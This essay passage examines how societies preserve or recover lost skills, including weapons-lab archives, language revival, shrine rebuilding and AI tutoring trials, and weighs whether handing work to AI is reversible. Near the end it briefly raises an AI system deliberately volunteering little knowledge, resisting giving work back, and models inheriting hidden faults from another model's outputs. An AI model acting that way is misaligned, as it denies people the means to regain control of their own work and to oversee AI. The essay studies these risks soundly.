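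Los Alamos and Livermore concentrated on how to carry out an underground test. According to the Department of Energy's *Quarterly Report* (1996), Los Alamos filmed four sessions in three months. In one, seven current employees and one retired one explained how to build the rack, the frame that holds the bomb and the instruments in the shaft. Livermore filmed people explaining how to lower the equipment and plug the shaft. The Pantex assembly plant brought together 31 people, eight of them retired, to talk through a single type of weapon. The plant's representative said the session produced good detail but that such sessions were very expensive.

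An audit by the Department of Energy (1998) found that Sandia had made more than 870 tapes of 132 interviews and panels for about $4.5 million, and that Los Alamos had filmed about 24 panels for about $400,000. That is roughly $34,000 per discussion at Sandia and $17,000 at Los Alamos, which is very little compared with the billions the government spends each year maintaining its nuclear weapons. Livermore had about 200 hours of interviews and a searchable database of more than 4,000 documents. The audit criticised the department for having no overall plan and nobody in charge. Pantex had stopped filming its interviews and wrote them up instead, because its officials thought the tapes added nothing useful.

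The group at the Y-12 plant that takes weapons apart asked for films of earlier disassemblies to improve its procedures and train its staff, and more than 280 people watched the tapes of one veteran, John Googin. At Livermore, a team later digitised thousands of films of old nuclear tests. *Weapons Physicist Posts Declassified Nuclear Test Videos to YouTube* (Scharping, 2017) reports that the team was already gaining new insights into the tests from the films. In both cases the recordings helped people who already knew the trade to do it better, and neither group was trying to recover an ability that everyone had lost.

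Los Alamos brought back John Richter, a retired designer of 42 warheads that the laboratory had built and tested, to help train new designers. Fialka's *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How* describes him lecturing on TITANS, the laboratory's course for them. His students had to work out why his last-minute design changes had succeeded and put the reasons into equations. Richter was sceptical. A manager told Fialka that designers under deadline pressure had left many changes unrecorded and the drawings out of date, so even a complete set of drawings would have misled a later reader.

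### Rocky Flats and Los Alamos today

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado is the best place to look for an archive that restored a lost ability. From 1952 to 1989, it made most of the plutonium cores, or pits, still in American weapons. Production ended after federal agents raided the plant over its environmental record. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures that went to a vault in Denver and were "nearly forgotten."

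Los Alamos is now the only place in the country that makes plutonium pits. Jason Kritter, who runs the laboratory's data division, writes in the spring 2026 issue of its magazine that the Rocky Flats records help its staff make better decisions and get better results (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The article gives no example of a process that anyone recovered from the records alone. One would be hard to find, because Los Alamos made the first pits in 1945 and has worked with plutonium ever since, so the people reading the records already knew a great deal about the metal.

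New workers learn the handling from other people. Because nobody can hire experienced pit-makers, the laboratory opened an academy in 2020. It has trained nearly 1,000 people to work in gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves where technicians handle plutonium. After lectures and tests, trainees practise in a mock laboratory with one instructor for every three students, then work under mentors in the real plant. They requalify every two years. The magazine's writer tried working in a glovebox, and her hands were tired within minutes. Her instructor, who had worked in gloveboxes for 19 years, corrected the way she picked up a roll of tape.

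The laboratory's wider programme is much larger than the one in the 1990s. Software called Terrier uses AI to search more than two million classified documents. Its manager calculated that cataloguing the laboratory's papers by hand would take about 2,000 years. To build the first version, staff had to interview weapons experts about how the important ideas are connected, so the archive became searchable partly because some experts were still there. Another team has filmed more than 100 experts over eight years.

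Engineers joining the project to design a new warhead now get a guided set of materials, which the laboratory estimates saves each of them 55 hours of searching, or less than a week and a half of work. But a physicist there says it takes five to ten years to become productive in weapons design. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, says of his generation's knowledge that "now a lot of it is gone." More than half of the staff have been at the laboratory for less than five years, so people who never met the speakers will soon have to learn from the tapes.

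Nobody has tried to restore a lapsed weapons skill from the archive alone, so we don't know whether it can be done. An archive's makers could test it cheaply while the experts are still alive by giving it to a competent outsider, asking her to do the job, and writing down every question she has to ask the experts. The American group that phoned about the laser electrodes ran such a test by accident.

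### A language revived from paper

Documents have done more to preserve the Myaamia language than they seem to have done for any weapon. Myaamia, also called Miami-Illinois, is the language of the Miami people, who lived south of the Great Lakes before the United States forced many of them west. The last people who had grown up speaking it died in the mid-twentieth century. About 250 years of written records survive, from dictionaries that French missionaries compiled around 1700 to linguists' notes from the early 1900s.

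In the late 1980s the linguist David Costa began to work out the grammar from these records. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe, taught himself the language as an adult with the help of Costa's work, and he and his wife used it at home with their four children. In 2001 the tribe and Miami University in Ohio set up a joint project, now called the Myaamia Center, which runs research and teaching. Children learn the language at summer programmes, and some families use it daily. Few speakers, if any, are as fluent as someone who grew up among other speakers.

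The revived language differs from the old one. The French spelling usually didn't show whether a vowel was long or short, so Costa had to infer many sounds from later records and related languages. Everyone who speaks Myaamia today also speaks English, which influences their Myaamia. Speakers have also coined words for things like computers. Wesley Leonard, a linguist and member of the tribe who studied the Baldwin family, argues that such changes are normal in a living language and don't make it less authentic. That is reasonable, but the tribe has recovered a usable language without the exact speech habits of its last speakers.

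Several advantages made this revival easier than most would be. Written sentences are examples of the skill itself, unlike a drawing of a weld. Related languages had survived, which helped Costa as neighbouring trades help a revived industry. The speakers also decide for themselves what counts as good Myaamia, whereas a team rebuilding a lost process for making vaccines couldn't adjust the standard to fit what it had recovered.

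### Rebuilding a shrine every 20 years

The Ise shrine in Japan uses the opposite method. About every 20 years, carpenters build new copies of its main halls on an empty plot beside the old ones, and other craftsmen remake its sacred treasures. Priests carry out the transfer to the new halls, and workers then take down the old ones. The first rebuilding took place in 690 and the sixty-second in 2013. Preparations for the next, due in 2033, began in 2025.

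The shrine at Ise is rebuilt every 20 years, which is often enough for carpenters who worked on one rebuilding to teach newcomers at the next. If carpenters work from age 20 to 65, everyone aged 20 to 45 at one rebuilding will still be working at the next. With a 40-year interval, only those aged 20 to 25 would be, and they would have seen the earlier rebuilding as trainees. With an interval of more than 45 years, nobody would be. The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on the interval for any society that wants to practise a skill only occasionally, though a person who has done something once, 20 years earlier, may not remember it well. Ise's carpenters also have years of preparation before each rebuilding and can work on other wooden shrines in between.

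The 2013 rebuilding reportedly cost about 55 billion yen, then more than $500 million. It produced more than 60 buildings and about 1,500 treasures and furnishings. Spread over 20 years, the cost is about $27 million a year, a high price for keeping a small group of crafts in practice. Believers pay because they want the shrine renewed, and this preserves the skills as a by-product.

The method has a long record of success, but civil wars interrupted it for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The builders who resumed it had written records and a living tradition of carpentry, and they built a recognisable shrine. But they appear to have put two of the inner shrine's storehouses in the wrong position, where they stayed until 1889. Because the original no longer exists, each generation can check its work only against the previous copy and the records, so small mistakes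 can persist for centuries. Rehearsal also doesn't guarantee a supply of materials. One of the ceremonial swords needs feathers from the crested ibis, which disappeared from the wild in Japan in 1981 and returned only through a breeding programme.

At Ise people rehearse by doing the whole job, which is rarely possible. When Nevada staff rehearsed an underground nuclear test in August 1996, they went through the reviews, briefings and control-room procedures and, according to the Department of Energy, evaluated trainees for the key positions. But they did not set off a bomb, so nobody could learn whether a prediction was right. Exercises like this did not prevent later doubts about whether the country could resume testing on time. They preserved coordination between teams better than they preserved the designers' judgement, which had depended on seeing predictions fail.

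### Steering by the stars, flying by hand

To find a ship's position by the stars, a navigator measures the angle between a star and the horizon with a sextant, notes the exact time, and works out the position using published tables. A good navigator can get within a mile or two, while satellite navigation is accurate to a few metres. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching this method in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, after officers became worried that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites.

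The US Navy's nine-year gap in teaching celestial navigation did little damage because others had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, international rules require merchant officers to learn it, and governments still published the tables. The Navy's new lessons took only a few hours, so an institution can restore a skill to its syllabus with little teaching time while teachers exist elsewhere. There seems to be no published test of whether the graduates could still find a ship's position years later. Celestial navigation has many steps that must be done in order, and people tend to forget such tasks within months. A single course ensures that officers learn the skill, but without regular practice at sea it does little to stop them from losing it.

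Airline pilots have the reverse problem. They all learn to fly by hand but then let the autopilot do most of the flying. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage hand flying when conditions allow, and European regulators gave similar advice that year. Neither specified how often pilots should practise, so the amount depends on the airline and the pilot. Hand flying costs almost no money, but it takes attention that a busy crew may need for other things. Pilots also can't normally practise at cruising height, where aircraft fly so close above one another that the rules require automatic altitude control. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew by hand.

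There is some evidence that hand-flying practice helps. In a study published in 2016, the psychologists Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a hand-flown approach in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land far more often, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Pilots were not randomly assigned to routes, so other differences may have contributed. Earlier simulator tests of Boeing 747 pilots suggested that the mental side of the job weakens most. If so, flying by hand with the map display on doesn't train the skills that most need practice, and pilots would also need to switch off the map sometimes and work out for themselves where they are.

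### Which kinds of know-how each method reaches

Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge (relational, somatic and collective) help explain why these methods succeed in different ways.

| Method | Relational | Somatic | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles on the laser | Little, since authors held things back or didn't know what mattered | None | Only what readers in the same field already share |
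| Filmed interviews and records | Much of it, if someone asks the right question | Shows the movements but gives no practice | Stories and past verdicts, which need a working community to apply them |
| Myaamia from documents | Most of the vocabulary and grammar | Pronunciation, roughly, through new practice | A new community's usage, not the old one's |
| Rebuilding Ise | Yes, from colleague to colleague | Yes | Yes, while carpenters and priests continue |
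| A course in celestial navigation | Yes | A little, which fades | Borrowed from the merchant service |
| Hand flying | Already learned in training | Yes | Partly, if crews also practise deciding without the aids |

Documents work best for preserving relational knowledge, which is easiest to collect while experts can still answer questions. People still need a teacher for the other two kinds, as the glovebox trainees do after reading the rules.

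Rehearsal can also preserve knowledge that people don't realize they have. If the makers of Fogbank had kept making a small batch every few years with the same materials and equipment, the process would probably have kept working without anyone discovering the impurity it depended on. An archive would have preserved only the part of the process that the makers understood.

That protection fails if the materials change, which might happen once AI-run factories supply them. But the staff of a small human workshop would at least find out when a batch failed, and could compare it with a good one from the previous year.

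## Can AI teach people the skills they have lost?

In the optimistic case, AI could help people relearn lost skills. A beginner with only an archive can't phone the people who wrote it, as one group of laser builders did, but she could question an AI system that has read the archive and perhaps does the work itself. The system could explain the work, coach each learner one to one, and record what the last experts do before they retire.

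If AI coaching worked, it would shorten one of the main delays in bringing back a trade. In the example of ten industries that all needed welders, the tenth waited a decade because there were too few teachers. With enough AI coaches, all the new welders could train at the same time and finish within five years. In Henrich's model of how populations keep their skills, if coaching reduced the typical learner's shortfall (α) from 7 to 6, a profession could maintain its skill level with about 227 learners instead of 616.

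### What learners keep when the tutor has gone

The guided tutor in the Turkish school trial raised practice scores but not test scores, so the relevant results here are from tests taken without AI.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues got a better result with Harvard physics students in a trial published in 2025. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives the preliminary figures. Each of 194 students took one lesson at home with a chatbot and another in class, and half of them started with the chatbot. They averaged 4.4 on a short test after the chatbot lesson and 3.6 after the class. Their gains were about twice as large with the chatbot, which implies that they started at around 2.8. The class was a good one, in which students worked on problems together while an instructor gave feedback.

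According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the chatbot revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try a problem before seeing the answer. The instructors had also given it all the correct solutions. Teachers can easily do that for a skill people still have, but if everyone had lost the skill, nobody could write or check the solutions.

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, ran a much larger trial with 2,383 people, mostly students, on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Everyone took a test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or some unrelated videos, and then took a different test without help. Those with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained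 0.58 points less than those with a human tutor, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent. When the researchers analysed the mathematical and verbal halves separately, they could show equivalence only for mathematics.

The company Handshake AI ran and funded the study. No group spent the hour practising alone, so some of the gain with either kind of tutor may have come from practice. The second test also came straight after the lesson, as it did at Harvard.

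In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Some of the students could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, they scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who scored 56.3 per cent. A week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who scored 50 per cent. Their lead shrank by nearly half in points, but only by a quarter relative to the spread of scores.

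Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, and about 9 per cent, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them. Those few handed in better essays than the group without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. They had chosen how to use AI, so they may have been less interested from the start. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary coursework, where unsupervised students now finish mathematics problems faster if AI can solve them, but remember less of the material in supervised tests. The researchers inferred that these students were using AI, but did not observe it.

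Over longer periods, what students do between lessons seems to matter more than the tutor. *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) followed 89 students for seven weeks after a statistics lesson. Students who got AI questions adapted to their earlier answers averaged 78 on the final test. Those who got a fixed list of questions without feedback averaged 75, and those who could ask the AI whatever they liked averaged 67. The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. A printed quiz might have worked as well as the fixed list, and no group went without AI.

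People who already know a job may learn from AI differently than newcomers do. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which adults with less education kept a modest part of their gain after losing the assistant. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers worked better unaided after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. In the call-centre study, by contrast, newcomers gained most. If the lawyers' pattern is more common, AI would help former practitioners relearn a trade more than it would help newcomers learn it.

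### Skills in the hands

All of these learners were working with words and numbers, but surgery offers some evidence about physical skill. A surgical simulator can record every movement of the instruments, and software can compare a trainee with an expert several times a second. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies with 268 participants. Trainees with AI tutoring scored 0.20 points higher on a seven-point scale than those with expert instruction alone, but most of that difference came from one study with a high risk of bias. Hanna and colleagues call the two methods comparable and say their evidence does not support replacing human instructors.

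*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials with 281 medical students who had never operated. The AI tutor did better than the human tutor in a trial with 70 students and equally well in a trial with 124. The two reviews probably cover some of the same trials, so they don't independently support each other. Both suggest that AI can coach a physical skill when instruments measure the learner's movements and experts have already shown what good movements look like. Few workshops have such instruments yet.

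Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested general-purpose language models in a harder setting. For eight weeks, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped biology laboratory on five tasks, from measuring small amounts of liquid to procedures that took days. They had no teacher and no written method. The leading language models and the internet were available to 77 of them, and the other 76 had only the internet. Because people could misuse some of these skills, the researchers wanted to know how much AI would help beginners acquire them.

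| Share completing the three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by specialists and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate benefit. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and some harm. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests the models helped a little.

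The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. Two-fifths of the people with language models never showed the models a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models, perhaps because a video shows a technique that text can only describe. Of the people with only the internet, 55 per cent learned to keep cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. The laser builders who worked from written sources alone had all failed, but these beginners had videos, a stocked laboratory, and unlimited attempts.

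The trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the result is a poor guide to what AI could teach now. It is stronger evidence that a model's high scores on written biology tests don't show how much it can help a beginner with lab work.

### Learning from what experts do

Some of the know-how those beginners needed may have been missing from the models too. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that language models learn from publications that leave out much of laboratory practice. Scientists rarely publish which recipes need unrecorded adjustments, which materials vary between suppliers, or which approaches several groups have abandoned. Letting a model search a library doesn't help if nobody wrote the knowledge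 down. The argument is about research and has had little direct testing, but it fits the history of the Fogbank impurity.

AI could get around this by learning from what people do. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on a laboratory's unpublished failed experiments. The model chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did.

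Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried something similar with teaching. They gave GPT-4o records of mathematics lessons in which a pupil had made a mistake, with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. The model wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers then gave these steps to people who had never taught mathematics, and gave another group the steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. Those given the model's steps wrote replies closer in quality to the experts' replies. Polanyi would have expected the experts to leave something out of their own account, but he would not have expected a machine to supply it.

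One reason for caution is that GPT-4o both wrote the steps and scored the replies, although Cho and colleagues checked its scores against the ratings of eight experienced tutors. They also measured only the quality of the written replies, not whether any child learned more from them. A transcript captures nearly everything a tutor does in a text conversation, whereas a film of a glassblower leaves out the pressure of her fingers and the heat on her face. To record those, someone would have to fit her pipe with sensors while she still practised the craft.

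Other projects still depend on what experts can put into words. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes a system for the energy industry that would turn interviews and recordings of experts thinking aloud into a searchable store. It would probably collect the same kind of knowledge as Sandia's tapes, in a form that is easier to query.

### Doing the work and explaining it

An AI system that had run a workshop for years would learn things from its failed batches that no person had written down, but it might still be a poor teacher. In *StudentBench*, the most expensive AI tutor, GPT-5.5 Pro, produced about the same gains as one that cost a twentieth as much. It took 31 seconds to reply, while the fastest model took two. In mathematics, students with quicker tutors sent more messages, solved more practice problems and gained more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that learners may benefit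 more from a faster tutor than from a more capable one.

A more basic difficulty arises when machines and people do the job in different ways. A glassmaking system might judge heat with infrared cameras and turn the pipe faster than a person could, so an accurate account of its method wouldn't teach anyone to blow glass by hand. The system would have to teach the old human method, which it could learn only from recordings of people who had used it.

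One reply is that human masters can't fully explain their work either, and apprentices still learn from them. A master demonstrates, watches an attempt and says whether it was good. AI could coach the same way without explaining much, as the surgical simulators do. This is convincing for skills whose results can be measured, such as a joint that holds or a cell that survives. It is weaker for what Collins calls collective knowledge. If AI had made all the glass for 40 years, its judgment of a goblet would reflect standards that AI-made glass had helped to form, and learners would have no other standard to compare it with.

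### The workshop and the learner's time

Hong and colleagues gave their beginners a stocked laboratory, and they say the results don't show that anyone could have set one up. Fogbank's makers also had to build a plant before they could start, and an AI tutor couldn't have done that for them. But AI might help by supplying equipment and materials. If AI-run factories could make almost anything, people could order a furnace built to an old design and sand of the old purity. They would have to order these while the factories still worked, and learn to repair the furnace themselves.

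Cheap AI teaching also saves less than it seems to. In *StudentBench*, an hour with the cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents, compared with an assumed $75 for a human tutor. Suppose an apprentice needs 10,000 hours of practice, earns $20 an hour, and has a master beside her for one hour in ten, at $75 an hour. Her wages come to $200,000 and the teaching to $75,000. Replacing the master with AI would cut the total by about 27 per cent, but she would still need the 10,000 hours unless AI also taught her faster. The benefit would be larger where masters were too scarce to hire at any price.

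### Depending on the teacher

Relearning a trade from AI could take years, and the AI would have to remain available, accurate and cooperative throughout. But people may want to relearn the trade because the AI has failed in one of these ways. If a service shuts down suddenly, for example, people need to relearn the trade just when they can no longer use that AI to teach them.

Keeping an offline copy of an AI tutor would help. The cheapest tutor in *StudentBench* was Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without its maker. Its students' gains were statistically equivalent to those of students with human tutors. *StudentBench* tested each model separately without correcting for the number of tests, and Gemma passed narrowly, so its result may be partly due to luck. Still, six models passed, and a society could store several. It would also have to store computers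 and spare parts, and run the copies from time to time to check that they still work. A copy would protect people better against a company withdrawing its product than against a general breakdown of the industries that make computers.

An older model might teach the human method better than a newer one, because it would have been trained when people still did the work and wrote about it. But its advice, like an old manual's, would be based on the materials available then.

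A flawed skill may be harder to notice than a missing one. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mis-skilling" for learning a flawed skill that looks like the real one. It cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made worse diagnoses than students who saw none, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right. Mis-skilling is more dangerous when mistakes take longer to show, since a glassblower sees a goblet crack if it cools too quickly, but a bad weld may hold for 20 years.

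Asking a second AI system is a weaker check than it sounds. When Bisht and colleagues put open scientific questions to 12 leading models from four companies, their answers tended to be similar. If several models had learned the same mistake, comparing them would only make learners more confident in it. Bisht and colleagues also cite work by Cloud and colleagues, who trained one model on number sequences generated by another. The trained model picked up a tendency of the other that nobody could see in the numbers. A small offline model trained on the main system's output might therefore share its hidden faults.

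A teacher can also fail learners without telling them anything false, as the more guarded laser laboratories did by volunteering nothing. A company that sells AI labour has little reason to teach its customers to manage without it, and might design its system to volunteer as little. Learners would probably blame themselves for their slow progress. An AI system that resisted giving work back would be a much larger problem than poor lessons. A copy of the system stored before anyone suspected trouble could still be useful, as long as it didn't already tend to resist.

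Living experts are the best check on AI teaching while they are still available. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors read every message that an AI tutor drafted and revised it until they would have sent it themselves. Pupils who received these messages solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone. The trial was small and its organisers had built the tools, but it shows that AI lessons supervised by experts can be no worse than the experts' own.

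Supervising could also let the last experts help train people for longer. In the glassblowing example, a ten-year apprenticeship under the youngest blower had to begin by year 25, because she retired at 65. Judging a goblet takes less strength than blowing one, so if AI did the daily coaching and she could still judge finished work at 75, apprentices could begin as late as year 35. She would need to examine human work regularly in the meantime, since she might judge it poorly after 45 years without practice.

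The lessons, like an archive, are easiest to test while there are still plenty of masters. A workshop could train a group of beginners using only an offline copy, then switch it off and ask the masters to judge the beginners' work. The masters could correct the lessons where the work was poor, and the beginners who succeeded could check the next group. Nobody seems to have tried this with a whole trade, although almost every trade still has working masters who could take part.

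## When a handover of work to AI counts as reversible

Someone who wants to hand work to AI now and decide about succession later can argue that people would still vote, own property and make laws, so they could take the work back if they regretted the arrangement. That is plausible where people keep doing part of the job, as the colonoscopy doctors and call-centre agents did. It is much less certain where AI does the whole job, because the machines could run well for decades while everything people would need to take the work back disappeared.

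Whether a handover is reversible depends on how long people can wait for humans to take the work back. If the AI systems controlling a power grid fail, human operators have to take over within minutes, but readers who tire of AI-written novels can wait a generation for new novelists.

### Five conditions and a test for each

To take work back, people need living practitioners, enough learners, usable plant and suppliers, a motive to return, and the power to do so. If these five conditions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, because a society that pays for drills will probably also do more to look after its suppliers and meet the other conditions than one that neglects drills.

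| Condition | A test people could run | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Living practitioners | Switch the AI off without warning, time people on ordinary and rare cases, and test them again after two weeks of practice | They still miss the standard after the two weeks |
| Enough learners | Train one intake without AI and count how many reach the standard | Fewer people qualify than retire |
| Usable plant and suppliers | Make a batch using only tools and materials that people could get without AI-run factories | The batch fails, or a part has no other source |
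| Motive | See whether the budget for drills survives a bad year | The owner cancels the drills to save money |
| Power | Take one real job back from AI, against the wishes of those who profit from it | The order is refused, or delayed until people forget it |

The drill for practitioners has two stages because a bad first day matters far more in running a power grid than in writing novels. Regulators already require something similar in a few jobs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they can resume. They also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, using a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot needs only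 three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, so a pilot could meet that rule and still be unable to navigate without the map display.

Estimates of how much practice would be enough are mostly guesswork. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a model in which requiring people to do a fifth of all tasks without AI, for example through one AI-free day a week, preserves 92 per cent more capability than having no such rule. That figure comes from one setting of the model, and because it is relative, the amount of capability preserved could still be very small.

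A trade can run short of learners while its practitioners still pass every drill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop training for work they expect AI to take over. Students could therefore abandon a trade years before any machine can do it.

Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain people later is no substitute for keeping skilled people now. Suppose an organisation always needs one unit of skill, loses 10 per cent of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods before new training takes effect. It must start with 1.372 units, because three losses of 10 per cent reduce that to one by the time the training takes effect. An organisation that starts with only one unit will fall short, even if it begins training on the first day.

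A headcount can also hide a shortage of senior people. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, which received about 60 per cent more papers in 2025 than in 2024. It more than doubled its number of reviewers, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, grew by only 32 per cent. A revived hospital could likewise have plenty of nurses but too few people able to run a ward.

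The test of plant and suppliers would have revealed the Fogbank problem early, because it requires people to check whether their old method works with today's materials. It is also the easiest of the five tests to fake. A workshop can order one special batch of sand for the inspectors' visit, so the inspectors should choose the date and the supplier.

### Who would pay to keep people in practice

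Companies will decide how much unaided work most people do, and keeping people able to take over from AI costs a company money. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) contains a proof that a firm minimising its costs will not go back to a person once an AI system does the job more cheaply, after allowing for the risk of errors. The proof assumes that human costs and the firm's other constraints stay the same, so it comes close to being true by definition. The paper's exceptions are more useful. The firm might go back if people became more skilled, the AI became riskier, or a regulator intervened, though deskilling makes it less likely every year that people will become more skilled.

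Firms have some reason to keep their workers skilled, because AI sometimes fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that can involve its workers more closely in work that AI does better. This lowers output today but leaves the workers more skilled if the AI breaks down. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm is less likely to need this fallback and so has less reason to maintain it. The workers can also take their skill to another employer.

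Firms that can't outbid one another on pay may attract people by offering jobs that build skill. In the model, this can shift practice from the weakest workers towards the stronger ones, which might help a later return to human work because a few experts could teach others. But the incentive lasts only while firms are competing for workers, so a firm that expects to hire nobody has no reason to offer good training.

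*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about society as a whole. AI users get the immediate gains but don't bear the full cost of the skill that everyone loses, so they can adopt more AI than is good for society. In Battu's model, as in Lambiotte's, cutting back AI use may not restore the skill, and people have to rebuild it deliberately.

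### What an open option is worth

Economists worked out how to value this kind of flexibility by studying land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still build on it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, argued that a decision-maker who may learn more later has an extra reason to put off a step that nobody can undo. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying.

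Suppose handing some work over to AI gains society 10 units of whatever it values, and there is a 30 per cent chance that people will regret the handover and accept a loss to reverse it.

| Situation | Gain | Expected cost of return | Spending on upkeep | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return would cost 20 | 10 | 30% of 20 = 6 | 0 | +4 |
| Skills erode, so return would cost 80 | 10 | 30% of 80 = 24 | 0 | −14 |
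| Society pays 3 to keep skills alive, so return would cost 20 | 10 | 6 | 3 | +1 |

Without spending on upkeep, the handover breaks even when return costs about 33, since 30 per cent of 33 is about 10. People who estimate the return cost on the day of the handover, while every practitioner is still at work, will get 20 and approve a plan that is really worth −14. They need to estimate what return will cost when they are most likely to want it.

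With 3 spent on upkeep, the handover is worthwhile only if the return cost stays below about 23. If the drills are poor and the cost rises to 40 anyway, the plan is worth −5. When upkeep works as it does in the table, it cuts the return cost by 60 units, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of regret is above 5 per cent. That includes cases where people are 90 per cent sure they will never want the work back.

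With the same numbers, a firm that bore only a tenth of the cost of return would gain 7.6 from the handover without upkeep and 6.4 with it. It would skip the upkeep and still call the handover a success, while society as a whole lost 14.

The table also assumes that people who regret the handover always go back. If they would lose 50 by living with it and 80 by going back, they would live with it. The handover would then be worth −5 instead of −14, but it would be irreversible in practice. These people might look content, since none of them would be trying to go back.

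Waiting may be better than any of these plans. If people could find out first whether they would regret the handover, they would go ahead only in the 70 per cent of cases that turn out well. Waiting would then be worth 7, minus the loss from delay. Even in the favourable case where the loss from returning is 20, waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 3.

This advantage depends on people learning about the consequences whether or not they go ahead. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed this "independent learning". The assumption fits part of the succession question. Philosophers can debate what a good future would be without handing any trade over to AI, and might even get more done with AI doing the chores. But people may have to let AI run part of an economy to learn how it behaves when it runs one.

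As a compromise, people could hand over a tenth of the work first, and the rest only if they have no regrets. Even if they let the skills for that tenth erode, and taking the work back would mean a loss of 8, the plan is worth 1 − 2.4 + 6.3, or about 4.9, before counting the delay. But the tenth has to be a fair sample of the whole, and some dangers may appear only when AI does nearly everything.

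### The skills to judge AI and the skills to replace it

During the wait, people would need some skills to judge whether the AI was doing good work, and others to do the work themselves if it wasn't. A society that didn't keep both might be able to take the work back but never realise that it should, or realise its mistake and be unable to correct it.

Judging the work would probably take far fewer people than doing it. A few dozen engineers can inspect a sample of the country's bridges, while building them takes thousands. That makes the skill of judging easier to preserve, but Gan and Gan found a reason why organisations might let it decline as AI improves.

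In their model, an organisation has an AI checker and people who can both find errors. Each period it decides how much to spend on keeping those people in practice. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to catch while it is working, so the organisation spends less on their practice. In their numerical illustration, the organisation catches 99.3 per cent of errors with the best checker and 86.8 per cent with the weakest. When the checker first fails, the organisation that had the best one catches 21.5 per cent, while the organisation that had the weakest catches 75 per cent. The gap narrows to six percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once.

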